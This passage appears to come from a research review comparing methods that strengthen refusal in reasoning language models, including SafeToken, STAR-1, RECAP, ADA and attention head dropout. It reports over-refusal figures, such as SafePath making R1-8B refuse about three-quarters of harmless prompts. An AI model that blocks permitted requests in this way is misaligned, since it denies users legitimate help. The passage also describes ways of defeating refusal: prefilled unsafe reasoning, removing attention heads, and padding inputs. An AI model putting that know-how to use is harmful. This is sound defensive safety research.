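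Yang, Yu and colleagues went further and replaced the phrase with a single artificial token, SafeToken. The token doesn't correspond to any word. It has its own embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the model, and training adjusts only that vector:

$$\max_{e}\sum_{(x,t,y)}\log P_\theta(t,y\mid x,e)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $x$ is the request, and $t$ and $y$ are a safe trace and answer from a set of 1,000 examples modelled on STAR-1. The model's weights, $\theta$, stay fixed. For R1-8B, the method therefore trains 4,096 numbers instead of 8 billion, which takes minutes on one graphics processor. The system then inserts the token between each request and the trace.

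R1-8B complied with 2.2% of StrongREJECT requests when the token came after the request and 41.9% when it came before, a higher rate than with no token. Yang, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal fails at the first token of the trace. But the causal mask could also explain the result, since only a token placed after the request can combine information about the request with the learned safety signal.

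### What the fixes cost in over-refusal

Yang, Yu and colleagues also compared SafeToken with other methods. In the table, the first two figures for each model are harmful compliance rates, and the third is over-refusal on XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | R1-8B, StrongREJECT | R1-8B, WildJailbreak | R1-8B, XSTest | Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT | Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | Qwen3-8B, XSTest |
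|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 37.3 | 50.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 39.8 | 1.6 |
| SafeChain | 33.6 | 37.3 | 3.6 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety phrase, no training | 10.5 | 29.8 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 18.4 | 6.0 |
| SafePath | 2.6 | 0.8 | 74.8 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| STAR-1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 44.8 |
| SafeToken | 2.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 11.2 |

STAR-1 almost eliminated R1-8B's compliance with plain harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from 13 (5.2%) to 63 (25.2%). SafeToken reduced harmful compliance nearly as much on StrongREJECT and caused less than half as much over-refusal, but it was much weaker against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a disguise can lead the model to misclassify a harmful request as harmless before the token has any effect.

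The most surprising result is that R1-8B refused three-quarters of the harmless requests after SafePath training. The main results from Jeung and colleagues include no over-refusal test, so this problem was easy to miss. The effect on general knowledge also differs between the two studies. R1-8B's score on the MMLU benchmark stayed at about 53% in the original study but fell from 69.9% to 58.2% in the later one. Yang, Yu and colleagues may have trained a harsher version of SafePath than its developers did, and they had an interest in SafeToken doing well.

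Safety training can also make a safe model less safe. Qwen3-8B complied with 5.8% of StrongREJECT requests before SafeChain training and 38.3% after it. Zhu and colleagues saw a smaller increase in Qwen3-4B, from 9.5% to 21.0%. The SafeChain examples may have replaced a strong tendency to refuse with a weaker one.

Overall, this comparison is consistent with Ri and colleagues' finding that interventions mostly raise over-refusal. It doesn't show whether any of the methods would keep working with long inputs or long traces.

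### The end of the trace

Yin and colleagues' method is meant to repair the refusal cliff, the drop in the refusal signal as a model closes its trace. Cliff-as-a-Judge doesn't change the closing tokens themselves. It selects training examples for which the drop is largest. If $I$ is the highest refusal score in the trace and $I'$ is the score at the end, the selection score is

$$\text{MS}=I-I'$$

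Yin and colleagues ranked 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples by this score and fine-tuned on the top 700. That is 1.75% of the examples, which fits the 1.7% given in their abstract but not the 1.3% given in their introduction.

| Training data | R1-8B, JailbreakBench | R1-8B, WildJailbreak | R1-7B, JailbreakBench | R1-7B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 19.0% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
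| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a guardrail | 4.0% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples achieved most of the reduction in harmful compliance and preserved general ability slightly better than the full dataset. R1-7B's score on a harder version of MMLU fell by 0.7 points with the 700 examples and by 2.5 points with the full dataset. The results don't include over-refusal.

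This table lacks a random selection of 700 examples. Other researchers have restored refusals with far fewer, so a random set might have worked about as well. Without that comparison, the results don't show that the cliff identifies especially useful examples. They also don't show that training repaired the cliff, because ordinary fine-tuning on these examples could have changed the model's behaviour from the first token. Yin and colleagues scaled all traces from 0 to 100, so their plots can't show whether the method works better on short traces than on long ones.

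### Recovering from bad reasoning

STAR-1 and similar datasets contain only traces that go well, so a model trained on them gets no practice at correcting itself. AdvChain, which Zhu and colleagues propose to counter the snowball effect, deliberately adds mistakes. They made 800 examples by having a second model insert two passages into STAR-1 traces, one that begins to justify the harmful request and another that rejects this reasoning. Another 200 examples have harmless requests, and their traces briefly turn towards refusal before correcting themselves.

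After training, R1-7B's harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 45.1% to 2.0%, while its over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. Training with STAR-1 instead resulted in 6.0% harmful compliance and 42.0% over-refusal. Accuracy in mathematics and coding stayed within about two points of the original.

This comparison is fairer than most because the harmful prompts and the basic traces come from the same dataset. But AdvChain's harmless examples could have reduced over-refusal even without the inserted doubts. Training on 800 ordinary refusals and 200 ordinary helpful answers would show how much the inserted mistakes add. AdvChain also trains the model to write the whole trace, including the mistake, so it could teach the bad reasoning along with the correction.

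Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, avoids this by supplying the mistake. Before training, they gave models the first 200 words of another model's trace and let them continue. The safety score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 72% to 35% when the opening came from the least safe model, but was 74% when the opening came from its own traces. Both openings were the same length, so their content must have caused the drop.

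RECAP turns this weakness into a training exercise. For half of the safety prompts, the trace begins with up to 500 words of bad reasoning. On harmful requests this text leans towards compliance, and on harmless ones towards refusal. The model writes several continuations, and each receives a reward $R_i$ based on its final answer. Training then makes a continuation more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

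$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The calculation leaves out the supplied words, so the model never learns to write them. If one in eight continuations recovers and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the successful one scores about 2.6 and the others score −0.4. Training therefore strongly favours recovery, which models rarely get to practise in ordinary reinforcement learning.

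Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were mathematics problems. The table gives the results for R1-8B in percent, and higher is better.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, after a bad opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
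| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness, XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

RECAP improved safety without the usual increase in over-refusal. Its good results on ordinary prompts matter most, because few users can write the opening of a model's trace. R1-8B still gave unsafe answers 12% to 21% of the time under five attacks it hadn't seen in training.

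Further experiments support the idea that the model learns from having to recover. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe openings instead of unsafe ones, the model did worse than with no openings, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing. Giving every harmful prompt an unsafe opening worked less well than giving one to half, because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself. Longer openings helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

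One test comes close to measuring the effect of a long trace. Peng and colleagues supplied an opening of bad reasoning, let the model respond, then told it to start again and supplied the opening once more. Over three rounds, the share of safe answers fell from 98.7% to 97.4% with RECAP, and from 79.2% to 69.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. If each opening was 200 words long, as in the earlier tests, the final trace contained about 600 words of bad reasoning plus the model's own replies. Each round added another attempt to mislead the model as well as more text, so the decline may have little to do with length. RECAP's effect after long stretches of unrelated reasoning, such as solving a puzzle, remains unknown.

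### Refusing partway through an answer

Some models refuse only in the first few words of an answer. To fix this, Qi and colleagues proposed fine-tuning them on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tests this remedy on longer openings. The researchers supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether the model refused within the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, the original Gemma-2-9B model refused 0.4% of the time, and the version with Qi and colleagues' training refused 58.1%. Across models and datasets, models with such training refused about 40% of the time on average at this depth and more often after shorter openings, so the training moved the failure further into the answer without removing it.

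The same paper proposes ADA, an alternative that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Both of its versions use the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The simpler version needs no training. Every 100 tokens, it makes a temporary copy of the answer, inserts the opening tokens, and has the model write up to 20 more. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues. The checks increase the number of tokens the model writes by up to about 20%.

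This version works only as well as the model's existing safety training allows. With 500-token harmful openings, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, but it was less reliable with a small DeepSeek model.

The second version trains a probe on the activations at the inserted tokens. The training data came from 30,000 conversations, with readings every 25 tokens up to a length of 500. In tests, the probe detected nearly all harmful answers, including those from the DeepSeek model, at lengths up to 2,500 tokens, five times the training length. Few safety methods have shown good results that far beyond the lengths they were trained on.

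However, the test lengthened the harmful answer, which gave the probe more evidence of harm. Padding adds no such evidence, so a probe that works after 2,500 harmful tokens could still fail when 50 are hidden among thousands of harmless ones.

### Spreading refusal across attention heads

If refusal depends on a few attention heads, anything that disrupts those heads could disable it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how strongly their output points along the refusal direction, whether towards refusal or away from it. Removing the top 50 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B made it fulfil requests it normally refused.

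Their remedy, called attention head dropout, switches off half of the heads at random while the model trains on refusals. The model can't rely on any particular head, so it should learn to refuse with many different combinations. Training minimises

$$-0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\!\left[\log \pi_\theta^{\text{half}}(y\mid x)\right]-0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\!\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term covers the model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions, with half the heads switched off. The second covers its responses to ordinary instructions, with all heads active, and protects its general ability.

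After this training, removing heads weakened refusal much more gradually. Four attacks that had succeeded 74% to 100% of the time on Llama-3-8B now succeeded at most 1.3% of the time, though one still worked on 21% of requests to Qwen2-7B. Over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless requests hardly changed, going from 62.6% to 60.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2-7B.

The main comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement could come from extra training on refusals. Fine-tuning on the same examples with all heads active would separate that effect from the effect of turning heads off during training.

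Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied attacks rather than length, but spreading refusal across heads might also help with dilution. If padding weakens some heads much more than others, a model with many refusal heads is more likely to keep enough of them working. Spreading refusal offers little protection if padding weakens them all. The training also prepares the model only for heads that produce no output, not for diluted heads, which could be more disruptive.

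### Safety training on long inputs

When safety training data is too short, the most direct fix is to train on long examples. *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 17,000 samples with an average length of 40,900 tokens. In some samples, a harmful question follows a harmless document, while in others, part or all of the document is harmful. The target response is always safe. An unrelated benchmark by Lu and colleagues, also called LongSafety, contains only test cases.

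The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. This takes far more compute than training a short phrase, and the larger models needed 16 high-end GPUs. The training limit was 32,000 tokens, less than the average sample length, so a lot of the samples can't have fit in full. Each model trained for 1,000 steps of eight samples, so it saw at most 8,000 samples, less than half of the dataset.

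All six models improved on the researchers' own long-context test, and their general abilities didn't decline. To test whether the long documents were necessary, the researchers removed them from the dataset and kept the same questions and answers. They combined this shorter dataset with general long-context training, so the model still practised reading long inputs. This combination improved safety on long inputs less than the full dataset did.

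This is the best evidence so far that short safety examples don't fully prepare a model for long inputs, even when it has learned to read them. But a question about a document makes little sense once the document is removed, so the short examples may have been worse training material for reasons other than their length. Keeping only the relevant passage would make a better short version, because it would shorten the input without changing the task.

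The test is also limited by its multiple-choice format, which measures whether a model can pick a safe response, not whether it would write one. The researchers cut text from the middle of inputs above 32,000 tokens, which could have removed some of the harmful passages. They also report some improvement on inputs longer than those used in training.

Long training examples could repair several problems at once. They might lead attention heads to weight harmful text more heavily, which would counteract dilution, or they might make distant positions more familiar to the model. Huang, Liu and colleagues didn't measure attention, so the mechanism is unknown. Chunking and head sharpening act on dilution more directly, but Chen and colleagues tested them on guardrails, not on a chat model's refusals.

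A stronger test would run the padding experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues on the same model before and after long safety training. If the training works, refusal rates should vary less with length. Training that only made the model refuse more at every length would leave the underlying problem in place.

The table lists each fix and the longest input or trace it was tested on. "Ordinary prompts" means the main experiments didn't vary the length of either. Compliance figures come from StrongREJECT and over-refusal figures from XSTest, unless the table names another test.

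| Fix | Mechanism it targets | Result | Longest length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | Little reasoning about safety | R1-8B: compliance 37.3% to 0.3%, over-refusal 5.2% to 25.2% | Ordinary prompts |
| SafeChain | Little reasoning about safety | R1-8B: compliance 37.3% to 33.6%, over-refusal 5.2% to 3.6% | Ordinary prompts |
| OpenAI's policy training, GPT-OSS-20B | Little reasoning about safety | Safe responses to inferred aims still fall from 89% to 48% as inputs grow | 64,000 tokens of input |
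| TARS | Little reasoning about safety | 94.5% safe under a rewriting attack, against 73.0% for supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary prompts |
| SafePath | Refusal lost at the start of the trace | R1-8B: compliance 37.3% to 2.6%, over-refusal 5.2% to 74.8% | Ordinary prompts |
| SafeToken | Refusal lost at the start of the trace | R1-8B: compliance 37.3% to 2.2%, over-refusal 5.2% to 11.6% | Ordinary prompts |
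| Cliff-as-a-Judge | Refusal lost at the end of the trace | R1-8B: compliance on JailbreakBench 32.0% to 5.0%, over-refusal not reported | Ordinary prompts |
| AdvChain | Errors that grow | R1-7B: compliance 45.1% to 2.0%, over-refusal 16.8% to 18.0% | Traces with one inserted error |
| RECAP | Errors that grow | R1-8B: safe answers 57.8% to 99.7%, helpfulness 90.4% to 91.9% | Three bad openings in one trace, about 600 words |
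| Qi and colleagues' mid-answer refusals | Refusal only at the start of the answer | Gemma-2-9B: refusal after a harmful opening 0.4% to 58.1% on AdvBench | At least 500 tokens of harmful answer |
| ADA with a probe | Refusal only at the start of the answer | Nearly all harmful answers stopped | 2,500 tokens of harmful answer |
| Attention head dropout | Refusal concentrated in a few heads | Llama-3-8B: attack success from 74–100% to at most 1.3% | Ordinary prompts and attacks |
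| Long safety examples | Safety data too short | Larger gains on long inputs than with the same questions and no documents | 32,000 tokens of input, with some gains beyond |
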